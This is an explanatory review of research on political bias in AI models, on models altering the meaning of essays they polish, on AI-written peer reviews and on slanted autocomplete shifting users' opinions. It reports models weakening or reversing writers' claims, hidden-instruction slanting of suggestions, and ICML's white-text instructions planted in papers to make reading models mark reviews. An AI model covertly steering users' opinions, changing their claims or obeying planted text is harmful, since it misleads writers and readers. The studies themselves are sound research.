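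Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. Both final scores were higher than those of any commercial model tested. GPT-5.5 did the final scoring, so the model had not merely learned to score well with Gemini. With the other three judges, its sentiment score was between 45.2 and 59.8 percent, still the highest under each judge.

Some of the rise in helpfulness is unsurprising, because the training prompts ("Tell me how good…") were worded almost exactly like some of the test prompts. The model's improvement from 82 to 98 percent on a separate set of paired requests written by Anthropic is better evidence.

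A model can apparently become much more consistent without becoming a centrist. Phan and colleagues had their model choose between policies and placed it on a scale where Joe Biden scores −9.4 and Mitt Romney 9.5. Training moved the model from −8.1 to −5.0, still on Biden's side of the scale.

The method's weak point is that it defines balance as the midpoint between two texts written by Gemini. If Gemini's right-wing answers were milder than its left-wing ones, the midpoint would be left of centre. Phan and colleagues checked that the two answers in each pair differed clearly, and 97.6 percent of pairs passed, but this doesn't show that the answers were equally far from the centre. The reward also had no separate term for accuracy, which matters when the evidence favours one side. Phan and colleagues reply that the training targets only the contested gap between the two framings and leaves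 consensus positions unchanged.

### Do paired topics deserve the same treatment?

The paired method assumes that a fair model would treat both topics alike. The assumption is reasonable for Obama and Reagan, both two-term presidents, or for MSNBC and Fox News. It is much less reasonable for veganism and the carnivore diet, since the evidence about their health effects may well differ. Another pair matches Hasan Piker, a socialist streamer, with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist.

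The strangest pair matches "systemic racism", which the left opposes, with "rugged individualism", which the right admires. A sensible model would praise rugged individualism on request but hesitate to praise systemic racism. Under the judge's instructions, this would count as bias towards the right.

Phan and colleagues argue that covert bias is detectable only in aggregate. This is a good reply to the objection that the paired topics are badly matched, if the differences mostly favour the same side. Suppose 40 of the 50 pairs get uneven answers only because of random mismatches between topics. About 20 would then favour each side, give or take 3. If 32 favoured the left and 8 the right, random mismatches would be a very poor explanation.

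The Sentiment Consistency score doesn't show whether a model favours one side overall, because it counts unevenness in either direction as a fault. A model that favours each side in 20 pairs gets the same score as one that favours the same side in 40. The judge recorded which side each difference favoured, but the percentages leave this out, so errors from badly matched pairs wouldn't cancel out even if more pairs were added. Counting by direction would fix this only if the mismatches didn't lean one way, and they could share a lean because the same small team chose all 50 pairs.

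Comparisons between models are more reliable because every model was tested on the same pairs. But a model could still raise its score by learning to treat different cases as if they were the same.

It seems more reasonable to require equal standards than equal verdicts. A model can reach a harsher conclusion about Fuentes than about Piker while answering questions about both as readily, applying the same standard of evidence and assigning blame in the same way. GPT-5.5's answers about the two religions fail this test, whatever one thinks of either religion. A defender could say that hostile text about Islam is more dangerous because Muslims are a minority in Western countries. That may justify some caution, but the company should then state that caution as a policy.

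Facts can also produce a political lean. Phan and colleagues cite research by Fulay and colleagues in which training models to be truthful made them more left-leaning, and they see this as a reason to correct models afterwards. The result could also mean that some of the truthful statements supported left-leaning views, in which case correcting the whole lean would make the model less accurate.

### Why the companies report so little bias

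OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) gives a much more favourable picture. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 1 on five "axes" of bias:

- dismissing the user's view as illegitimate
- amplifying the user's political stance
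- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing a political question without a good reason

The older models' worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real use and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of political bias.

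Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. Its main score, even-handedness, is the share of pairs in which a model gave both sides similar depth, engagement and evidence. Phan and colleagues tested four of the same models and got very different results.

| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic) | Sentiment (Phan and colleagues) | Helpfulness (Phan and colleagues) |
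|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 40.2% | 85.3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 26.8% | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 29.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 42.6% | 86.8% |

GPT-5 has the lowest score of the four models on Anthropic's test and the highest on the other two. This may be partly because Anthropic tested Claude and Grok with their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini without one.

The most important difference between OpenAI's estimate and the rest is that its 0.01 percent is a share of all replies, including recipes and computer code. If one reply in 200 were about contested politics (an invented figure), 0.01 percent of all replies would be 2 percent of the political ones. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions.

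OpenAI also scored each answer separately. GPT-5.5's criticism of Christianity might pass such a test, because the unequal treatment is visible only when that answer is compared with the one about Islam.

OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as bias only when the user did not request one side. Phan and colleagues request one side in every prompt, so much of the one-sidedness in the answers they received would not count as bias under OpenAI's rule.

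Researchers must also decide how much difference between two answers counts as bias. Phan and colleagues gave their judge 38 techniques to look for. Anthropic notes that the more dimensions a test includes, the fewer models will pass, and says it chose a "happy medium". Even with the same rubric, judges can apply different standards. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer looked neutral but did not do what the user had asked. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92 percent of pairs, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar test. This higher agreement does not necessarily make the models more accurate than people, since two models can miss the same things.

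Anthropic released its test, and Phan and colleagues ran it on newer models in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91 percent, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 90 percent, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 82 percent and Grok 4.3 scored 53 percent. Anthropic also included a section on political bias and even-handedness in a 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model.

### News summaries that drift to the centre

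A model may also remove a slant that it was supposed to keep. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarise 1,000 news articles, telling them either to use a left-wing, centrist or right-wing framing or to stay faithful to the original. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled each summary as left, centre or right. The table shows, for the five commercial models, how often the label matched the instruction.

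| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 92.4% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 93.6% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 95.2% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 95.2% | 32.4% |

Most of the summaries that failed to take the intended side were centrist, and very few took the opposite side. The shift toward the centre was stronger for right-wing summaries in all nine models, so a model can favour the centre and still lean left. An editor who wanted one summary for each side would often get a left-wing summary and a neutral one. Essays that people edit with a model can also become more neutral.

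Kennedy and colleagues attribute the drift to cautious safety training, but they did not compare models with and without it. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, may account for part of the drift. When the models labelled 12,000 articles in a separate task, all the commercial models, including Gemini, chose "centre" too often, so Gemini may have missed a slant in some of the summaries. Even the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the articles' existing labels only 48 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent for guessing.

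### Answers that follow the user's words

All these tests look for a lean in the model itself, but the lean also depends on who is asking. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models the same policy questions in the vocabulary of opposing sides, such as "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. The topics came from American, British and Australian politics.

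Changing only the terms moved answers by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, towards the side whose terms the question used. It reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2 percent for the three closed ones. Most of the reversals came from multiple-choice questions. In free text, which is closer to ordinary use, the rates were 9.8 percent for the open-weight models and 1.2 percent for the closed ones. The open-weight rate ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 percent depending on the judge.

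Politically loaded premises had a larger effect, averaging 1.14 points. Models also responded strongly when users stated their politics. The gap between answers to self-described liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 to 1.48 points, while a user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

If a model's answers lean toward each user's own politics, its average score could look neutral even though few of the answers are. Some evidence suggests that models follow liberal users further than conservative ones. OpenAI found that charged liberal prompts reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative prompts did.

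Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, found a similar asymmetry in GPT 5.4 mini. When users asked for information or an opinion, the model moved towards those who favoured more immigration but stayed close to neutral with those who wanted less. It moved in both directions on AI adoption.

### Results that depend on how researchers write the prompts

Chalkidis was mainly testing the prompts themselves. Many studies of political slant insert a topic into a fixed template, such as "give me a description of [X]". He compared 2,700 such prompts with 2,700 that Claude Opus 4.8 had written to imitate real users. Three human annotators found the imitations about as realistic as real prompts and the templates less realistic.

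Three other models rated the answers to both sets from −2 to 2, where 0 is neutral. For prompts meant to be neutral, GPT 5.4 mini's answers were on average 0.48 from neutral with the templates and 0.07 with the imitations. For requests for information about climate change, the figures were −1.63 and −0.39, where negative numbers favor the side that considers it urgent. The template's wording, "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", already implies that a response is necessary, so some of the apparent bias came from following a leading question. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85 percent of the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

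Phan and colleagues also used templates, and their results varied greatly with the wording. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71.0 percent for sentiment when the request began "Argue that" and 18.0 percent when it began "Tell me how". That gap is larger than the one between the best and worst commercial models in their table.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan also used a template, but it produced ordinary questions such as "Should we legalize cannabis?", which are probably less leading. Chalkidis's near-neutral results don't contradict the tilts they found, because his scale is much coarser. His judges could rate an answer only as neutral, as siding "substantially" with one side, which he set at 75 percent, or as siding with it exclusively. An answer that gave 60 percent of its argument to one side would probably count as neutral on his scale but show a clear tilt on theirs.

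## Human writing polished by a model

Models told to summarise news articles with a political slant often wrote neutral accounts instead. A model asked to improve a draft can similarly replace the writer's own opinions with a neutral account. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) note in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* that nearly two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT involve changing text that the user supplies.

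A writer can catch a bias in a model's edits more easily than a social worker can catch one in a model's summary, because the writer knows what she meant and can compare the edited version with her draft. But she can't see whether the model is changing thousands of other drafts in the same way.

Two large studies seem to disagree about whether polishing changes a text's meaning. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) found that models make a text's style more uniform but preserve its meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models change the meaning as well.

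### A hundred essays about money and happiness

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and gave the other 55 GPT-4o mini to use however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 were light users, who had the model write less than 40 percent of their text, if any. The other 27 were heavy users.

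GPT-4o then judged whether each essay answered yes, answered no or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than in the group without AI. If 30 percent of the unaided essays had been neutral (an invented figure), the share among heavy users would have been about 51 percent.

When one participant asked how money leads to happiness, the model's answer began by describing the relationship as "complex and multifaceted". Someone who pastes in an answer like that could end up with a neutral essay.

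Heavy AI users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays. Light users were similar to the group without AI in both their ratings and the content of their essays.

Random assignment makes the 45 people without AI comparable to the 55 with access to it, but the heavy users chose how much to use it. People with no firm view about money may have been more willing to let the model write, and their essays might have been neutral anyway. Comparing all 55 with the 45 would avoid this problem. If light users were neutral as often as people without AI, the increase across all 55 would be about 34 percent (68.9 × 27/55). With groups this small, that would probably not be statistically significant.

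Abdulhai and colleagues also conclude that the AI-written essays fail to convey the users' real opinions. They may be right, but their questionnaire before the task asked about AI and writing habits, not money, so they had no record of the users' earlier opinions to compare with the essays.

### How models edited 86 essays

A writer who drafts an essay alone and then asks a model for corrections has already decided what to say. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this more careful use with 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after getting feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model to compare each model's revision with the student's own.

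They converted every draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and plotted the embeddings on a two-dimensional map. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved the essays farther and mostly in the same direction, into an area of the map that contained no human essays.

Here are two changes that models made when the instruction was to revise for grammar:

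| Student's draft | Model's edit |
|---|---|
| "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" |
| Self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help" | They are "likely to be more of a hindrance than a help", but only "in the near term" |

Claude Haiku made the first edit, which reverses the student's reason but keeps the conclusion that America is not ready for self-driving cars, so the two now conflict. GPT-5 mini made the second edit, which turns a general judgment into a temporary one. The student who wrote that sentence left it unchanged when revising.

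Students sometimes changed their own arguments substantially when revising. One student wrote a fairly balanced draft that expressed a personal reluctance to buy a self-driving car, then argued in the revision that society should not adopt such cars widely. GPT-5 mini's general revision of the same draft instead included the statement "I support the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology".

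Abdulhai and colleagues report large shifts even for "minimal" and grammar edits, but these results depend on the instructions. The prompt for a minimal edit told the model to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length, which asks for a new version. The grammar prompt was narrower, but in the main results the model also received the expert's feedback, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording. Measured with one embedding, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved essays by an average of 0.042 with the feedback and 0.013 without it. A plain request to fix the grammar therefore seems much safer than the main results suggest.

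It is also unclear how much of the shift in a common direction reflects a change of opinion. Abdulhai and colleagues interpret it as a move towards supporting self-driving cars, and their examples fit. But the models also changed the style consistently. In general revisions they cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and added 57 to 90 percent more adjectives, which makes a personal essay read like a report. The map can't separate a change of style from a change of opinion. Counting how many of the 86 essays changed sides would be a more direct test.

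The models' edits made the essays more emotive as well as more impersonal. Positive emotional words rose by 37 to 54 percent and negative ones by 24 to 38 percent, while the students' own revisions changed these by less than 5 percent.

### Peer reviews written by AI

Because essays written for an experiment have no consequences, Abdulhai and colleagues also looked at peer reviews for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference. ICLR reviewers score each submitted paper and explain its strengths and weaknesses, and the conference publishes the reviews.

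In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran a detector on the reviews for the 2026 conference, and it labelled 15,899 of them fully AI-generated. Pangram, which published the analysis, sells the detector. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated that models may have written or substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the review text at four AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024.

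Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that had both a review labelled human and one labelled AI-generated. They used GPT-4o to extract up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review. The table shows how often some of these strengths and weaknesses appeared.

| Point in the review | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Clarity, as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
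| Writing and presentation, as a weakness | 12% | 4% |
| Relevance, as a strength | 10% | 7% |
| Novelty, as a strength | 17% | 16% |
| Generalization, as a weakness | 11% | 18% |
| Scalability, as a weakness | 3% | 7% |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 2% | 4% |

The AI reviews included much less about whether a paper was easy to follow, likely in part because a model can get through a badly written paper without the frustration a person would feel. They more often included questions about whether a method would work in other settings or at a larger scale, which a reviewer could ask about almost any paper in the field.

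AI reviews also gave higher scores. The averages were 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.30 points or about 7 percent. ICLR's scores go up in steps of two, so this is as if one AI review in seven gave the next score up. The paper overstates the difference, as a full point in the abstract and as 10 percent in the results section.

The higher scores from reviewers who used a model don't quite show that they handed over their judgement as well as the writing. Emi argues that they do, because reviewers who used a model only to express their own opinion would give the same average score as everyone else. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of the same papers, so better papers can't explain the gap, but differences between the reviewers might. Someone who lets a model write the review may care less about the result and be more lenient even without one.

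The figure of 21 percent is also uncertain because detectors make mistakes. Saha and colleagues had models polish human reviews from before 2018, and Pangram labelled 3.1 percent of the polished reviews as AI-generated. At that rate, polishing could account for at most about 3 of the 21 percentage points, even if every reviewer had used a model to polish their own review. Reviews that a model expands from a reviewer's notes are harder to classify. Saha and colleagues also had models expand notes averaging 163 words into reviews averaging 679 words, and calling these reviews either human or AI-generated would be misleading.

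Conferences have different rules about this. Abdulhai and colleagues describe AI-generated reviews as prohibited at ICLR, but ICLR (2025) says the core of its policy is that reviewers who use a model must disclose it and are responsible for its output. According to Emi, the guidelines allow help with spelling and grammar, but having a model write the whole review may breach the code of ethics.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two review policies in 2026, one that banned models and one that let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish the review. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the organisers rejected 497 papers because reviewers connected with them had broken the rules they had agreed to. Saha and colleagues explain that ICML hid instructions in white text in the papers, telling any model that read them to leave a secret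 mark in its review. This catches reviewers who upload the paper, but would miss those who paste in only a finished review for polishing. Saha and colleagues conclude that no current detector can enforce a rule that permits only polishing.

### Did writing become more uniform after ChatGPT?

Measuring homogenization requires a large collection of texts because it is a property of the group, not of any single text. Sourati and colleagues used over 880,000 texts in all. To study changes over time, they used 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 379,583 local news articles from Patch.com and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers from the preprint site arXiv. These three sets begin in 2018. The news articles end in November 2023, and the other two sets end in November 2024.

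They measured each text's complexity with five features:

- the chance that two words picked at random from the text are the same
- the unpredictability of its vocabulary
- the average distance between grammatically linked words
- the number of different words divided by the total number of words
- the words that occur only once

For each month, the researchers calculated the variance of each feature across that month's texts, then averaged the five variances. If three stories have ratios of different words to total words of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the variance is 0.027. If the ratios are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, the average is still 0.60 but the variance is only 0.0017. A fall in this measure means that texts have become more alike in complexity, though they could still differ completely in subject and opinion.

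To look for a break when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Sourati and colleagues fitted this model to each collection:

variance = β₀ + β₁ · time + β₂ · onset + β₃ · post + error

"Onset" is 0 before the release and 1 after it, so β₂ measures a sudden jump. "Post" is 0 before the release and then counts the time since the release, so β₃ measures whether the trend became steeper or flatter. An asterisk marks a result significant at the 5 percent level.

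| Texts | Trend before (β₁) | Jump at release (β₂) | Change in trend (β₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | −0.0008* | −0.0427 | −0.0014* |
| Reddit stories | −0.0002 | 0.4161 | −0.0021* |
| Patch news | 0.0003* | −1.4054* | −0.0022* |

After ChatGPT's release, variety declined faster in the abstracts and began to decline clearly in the stories. The abstracts were already becoming more alike, so something other than ChatGPT must have started that trend. In the news articles, most of the change was a sudden drop at the release. It is hard to attribute that drop to ChatGPT, because reporters would have needed to adopt it almost at once. A change in how Patch published its articles could have the same effect.

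Sourati and colleagues then tested whether AI use predicts later changes in variety. A detector called Binoculars estimated the share of AI-written texts in each month, and the test (known as a Granger causality test) used an equation of this form:

v(t) = a + Σ bₖ · v(t − k) + Σ cₖ · u(t − k) + error

Here v(t) is the change in variance in month t and u(t − k) is the change in AI use k months earlier. If all the c values are zero, past AI use adds nothing to what past variance predicts. Sourati and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that they are all zero for the abstracts (p = 0.036, with lags of up to 5 months) and the Reddit stories (p = 0.002, up to 20 months), but did not reject it for Patch news (p = 0.114, up to 20 months). A version of the test that allows for curved relationships gave the same pattern.

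They suggest that editorial standards may have protected the news articles, but lack of data is at least as good an explanation. The Patch articles end only a year after ChatGPT's release, and a test with 20 lags of both variables leaves very little information for estimating the coefficients. The Reddit result has the same problem to a lesser degree, since the test fitted 41 coefficients to 62 months of data and ChatGPT existed for only the last 24 months.

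Even a significant result would not prove that AI was the cause, because AI use rose steadily in these years along with many other things that could affect how people write. An experiment provides stronger evidence that models can reduce variety.

### The same texts before and after polishing

Sourati and colleagues had three models rewrite 1,000 of the Reddit stories and 1,000 of the abstracts, all written before ChatGPT's release. In one prompt, the researchers asked only for the text to be rephrased. In another, they asked for "the best syntax and grammar" and any other necessary revisions, which let the models do more than correct errors. The table shows how the variance in complexity changed.

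| Model | Abstracts, rephrased | Abstracts, grammar | Stories, rephrased | Stories, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −18% | −16% | −24% |
| Llama 3 70B | −29% | +23% | −50% | −24% |

Sourati and colleagues report significant falls in variation of 21 to 50 percent, but Gemini Pro's 18 percent fall was also significant, while its 16 percent fall was not. Llama 3 increased variation among the abstracts when given the grammar prompt. That increase just misses significance on the main test (p = 0.066), but a second method, which resampled the texts, suggests it was real. Polishing usually made texts more alike, by an amount that depended on the model and the prompt. All three models are old, and newer ones could have a stronger or weaker effect.

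### Cues to who wrote the text

People's writing contains clues about their age, politics and personality. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess such traits from original texts, including speeches in the US Congress, student essays and Facebook posts, and then tested the classifiers on versions polished by a model. They scored the classifiers with F1, which is 1 for perfect predictions.

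The last column shows how much of the classifiers' advantage over guessing disappeared. For gender, it is (0.694 − 0.623) / (0.694 − 0.495) ≈ 36 percent.

| Trait | Original | Polished | Random guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
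| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

Sourati and colleagues report that the classifiers' performance fell by 6 percent on average. The classifiers were only slightly better than guessing to begin with, so they lost a large part of what they could detect.

On polished text, the classifiers' errors were also lopsided. They more often took Republicans for Democrats, younger speakers for older ones and women for men. This suggests that the models push writing towards the style of a particular kind of author. However, the evidence on party, age and gender comes entirely from congressional speeches, some from the nineteenth century. The classifiers had also not been trained on polished text, and an unfamiliar style can make a classifier favour one answer for reasons that have little to do with how a reader would picture the author. Training new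 classifiers on polished texts would show whether the cues to these traits are gone or have only changed form.

A check of individual words shows a milder effect. In the original texts, women used more negative emotion words than men, with an effect size of 0.25. Polishing reduced this to 0.09, a clear loss. Sourati and colleagues also count the link between loyalty and words about friends as lost, but the correlation only fell from 0.075 to 0.060 and stopped being statistically significant. The link between neuroticism and negative emotion words remained (0.190 before polishing and 0.199 after).

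Losing these cues is not always bad. Sourati and colleagues worry that the loss could hinder psychologists who study language and doctors who look for signs of depression in it, but they also acknowledge that the same cues can aid surveillance and discrimination.

### Can a text keep its meaning and still shift?

Sourati and colleagues concluded that polishing preserves meaning because 87 percent of the polished texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95 to their originals. Abdulhai and colleagues also used embeddings but concluded that meaning shifts. Understanding what the similarity score measures resolves most of this conflict.

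The score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in exactly the same direction. At 0.95, the angle between them is about 18 degrees, a larger difference than the score suggests. If both embeddings have length 1, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32. Abdulhai and colleagues found average shifts of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 on one of their embeddings when models expanded essays or made "minimal" edits. The two teams used different embeddings, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they don't contradict each other.

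The similarity scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline, because the embedding model Sourati and colleagues used, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, tends to give fairly high scores even to unrelated texts. Comparing each original with a different story on the same theme would show how much of the 0.95 comes from the subject alone.

More importantly, an embedding mostly captures what a text is about. An essay that opposes self-driving cars and one that supports them share most of their vocabulary, so their embeddings can be close. Claude Haiku changed only a few words of a long essay when it swapped the "perks" and the "cons", so the score would barely change, although the student would object to that edit more than to any other. Four of the researchers on Sourati's team also read 20 pairs of Reddit stories and rated them almost identical in meaning. That is reassuring about stories,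 but stories rarely have a thesis that an edit could reverse.

The direction of a model's edits matters as well as their size. Suppose a model moves each of 86 essays by a distance s. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the average essay moves by about s/√86, or roughly a tenth of s. If the directions are all the same, the average essay moves by the full s. Edits in the same direction can therefore shift a whole body of writing, even when each is too small for its writer to object to.

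Edits in a shared direction, however, make writing more uniform only if they move the more unusual texts further than the others, so that the texts end up closer together. If every essay becomes more formal by the same amount, the essays differ from each other as much as before. There is evidence that texts converge in complexity, where Sourati and colleagues measured a fall in variance, and in content, where the essays by heavy users in the money experiment clustered tightly.

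Both studies can therefore be right. A polished text usually keeps its subject and most of its claims, but its style moves towards a common standard and the model occasionally weakens or reverses a claim. Abdulhai and colleagues also found larger changes partly because they asked for more, giving their models expert feedback to act on.

### Indian and American writers

If polished writing moves towards a common style, people whose style is furthest from it have the most to lose. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone, while others could accept or ignore short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.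 The model helped during writing rather than polishing a finished draft, but both kinds of help could replace a writer's own style with a common one.

The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. To find out which group's writing had changed, Agarwal and colleagues compared Indians who had AI with Americans who did not, and then the reverse. AI moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing (an effect size of 0.22) more than it moved American writing toward unaided Indian writing (0.12). Both effects are small. The p-values also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the thousands of pairs compared come from only 118 people.

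The results for emails are more striking. A classifier could tell whether an Indian or an American had written an email without AI 82.9 percent of the time. With AI suggestions, its accuracy fell to 60 percent, while always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55 percent of the time. An email about leave doesn't mention festivals or food, so the difference lay in how people wrote. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the suggestions did not significantly reduce errors in the Indian texts.

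The content changed too. One Indian participant, writing without AI, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with AI, mentioned lamps and fireworks but also called the festival "a time filled with happiness and warmth", which would suit almost any holiday. A participant writing without AI described biryani in the Malabar style, served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney, while one using AI praised its "rich flavors and spices". The AI-assisted descriptions contain nothing false, but they read like they were written for someone who has never been to India.

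GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival. Sushi was the favourite food in three essays from the group with AI, while no Indian participant without AI chose it. These numbers are too small to show that the suggestions changed anyone's choice, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge.

### When polishing helps

The suggestions also saved the participants time, cutting the average task from 278 seconds to 180 for the Indian writers and from 232 to 161 for the Americans. The Indian writers had to accept more suggestions to get this benefit and edited them more often. Their vocabulary also became more varied, matching that of the Americans. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as the loss of a natural difference, but an examiner marking the essays might well call it an improvement.

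Whether a more standard style helps depends on what the reader should be judging. A scientist who writes a review in her third language has a view worth hearing, but awkward English may keep others from taking it seriously. Emi, who is very critical of AI-written reviews, agrees that a model can help such reviewers. Polishing may also help people who write in a dialect that readers look down on. Hofmann and colleagues found prejudice against African American English, so an applicant who writes in it might gain a lot from polishing.

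Polishing by a model is much less helpful when the personal or cultural detail is the point, as in an essay about Diwali or an application that asks who someone is, because the model can remove some of that detail while improving the sentences.

Even when polishing helps the writer, it may leave other people worse off. Sourati and colleagues point out that employers may come to prefer applications in the polished style over more distinctive but less conventional ones. Applicants who write without a model would then be at a disadvantage, and people who can't or won't hide their nonstandard English would still face prejudice against it.

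The amount of help matters as well. Light users in the essay experiment kept their own voice, and grammar edits without further feedback barely changed the students' essays. Saha and colleagues found that a model is more likely to add new content to a review when the reviewer uploads the paper or doesn't explicitly tell the model to preserve the content. A reviewer who wants only better English should therefore supply the review alone, tell the model to keep every claim as it is, and compare the two versions before submitting. Small words that set the strength of a claim, such as "will" and "likely", need the most careful checking, because a model can change them without making the sentence read any better or worse.

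## Autocomplete suggestions that lean one way

Unlike a model that polishes a finished draft, autocomplete in email programs and word processors suggests the next words as someone types, often before the writer has decided what to say. Slanted suggestions can end up in the text, as they did in the students' career plans. They may also change what the writer thinks, which researchers have tested by giving people an assistant whose suggestions favored one side.

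### An assistant with a view on social media

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post in an imitation Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without AI, a third received GPT-3 suggestions that praised social media, and a third received suggestions that criticised it.

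A suggestion appeared about 1.5 seconds after the writer paused. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key or keep typing. The researchers created the slant with hidden instructions. They first placed one before the writer's text, telling GPT-3 to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. GPT-3 still tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side, so they added another just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86 percent of the complete sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side.

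Independent judges then labelled what people had written. Without AI, people argued that social media is good in 28 percent of their sentences. The study reports that people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to do so. This figure comes from a logistic regression, so it is probably a ratio of odds, which would mean a rise to about 44 percent rather than 57 percent. The control group's odds are 0.28 / 0.72 ≈ 0.39, and 0.39 × 2.04 ≈ 0.79, which corresponds to a share of 0.79 / 1.79 ≈ 0.44.

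After the writing task, everyone answered a survey. In it, 35 percent of the people who had written without AI said social media is good for society, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant. The effect size was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Both effects are small, and less than half the size of the effect on the writing itself (0.5).

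Some people probably accepted suggestions just to finish a paid task, since the effect on the writing was largest among those who finished quickly. But that doesn't explain the whole effect, because people wrote an average of 63 percent of their sentences without accepting a suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the assistant's side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that the team also repeated the experiment on another topic, with a similar result.

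### The 2026 experiments

*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments, with 2,582 people in total. The table follows Dolan's account in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026).

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,485 | 1,097 |
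| Topic of the essay | Standardised testing in education | The death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Slant | For testing | Liberal or conservative, depending on the topic |
| Opinions measured | After writing | Weeks before writing, and after |
| Compared with | No AI; a list of the AI's arguments | No AI; a warning before writing; an explanation afterwards |

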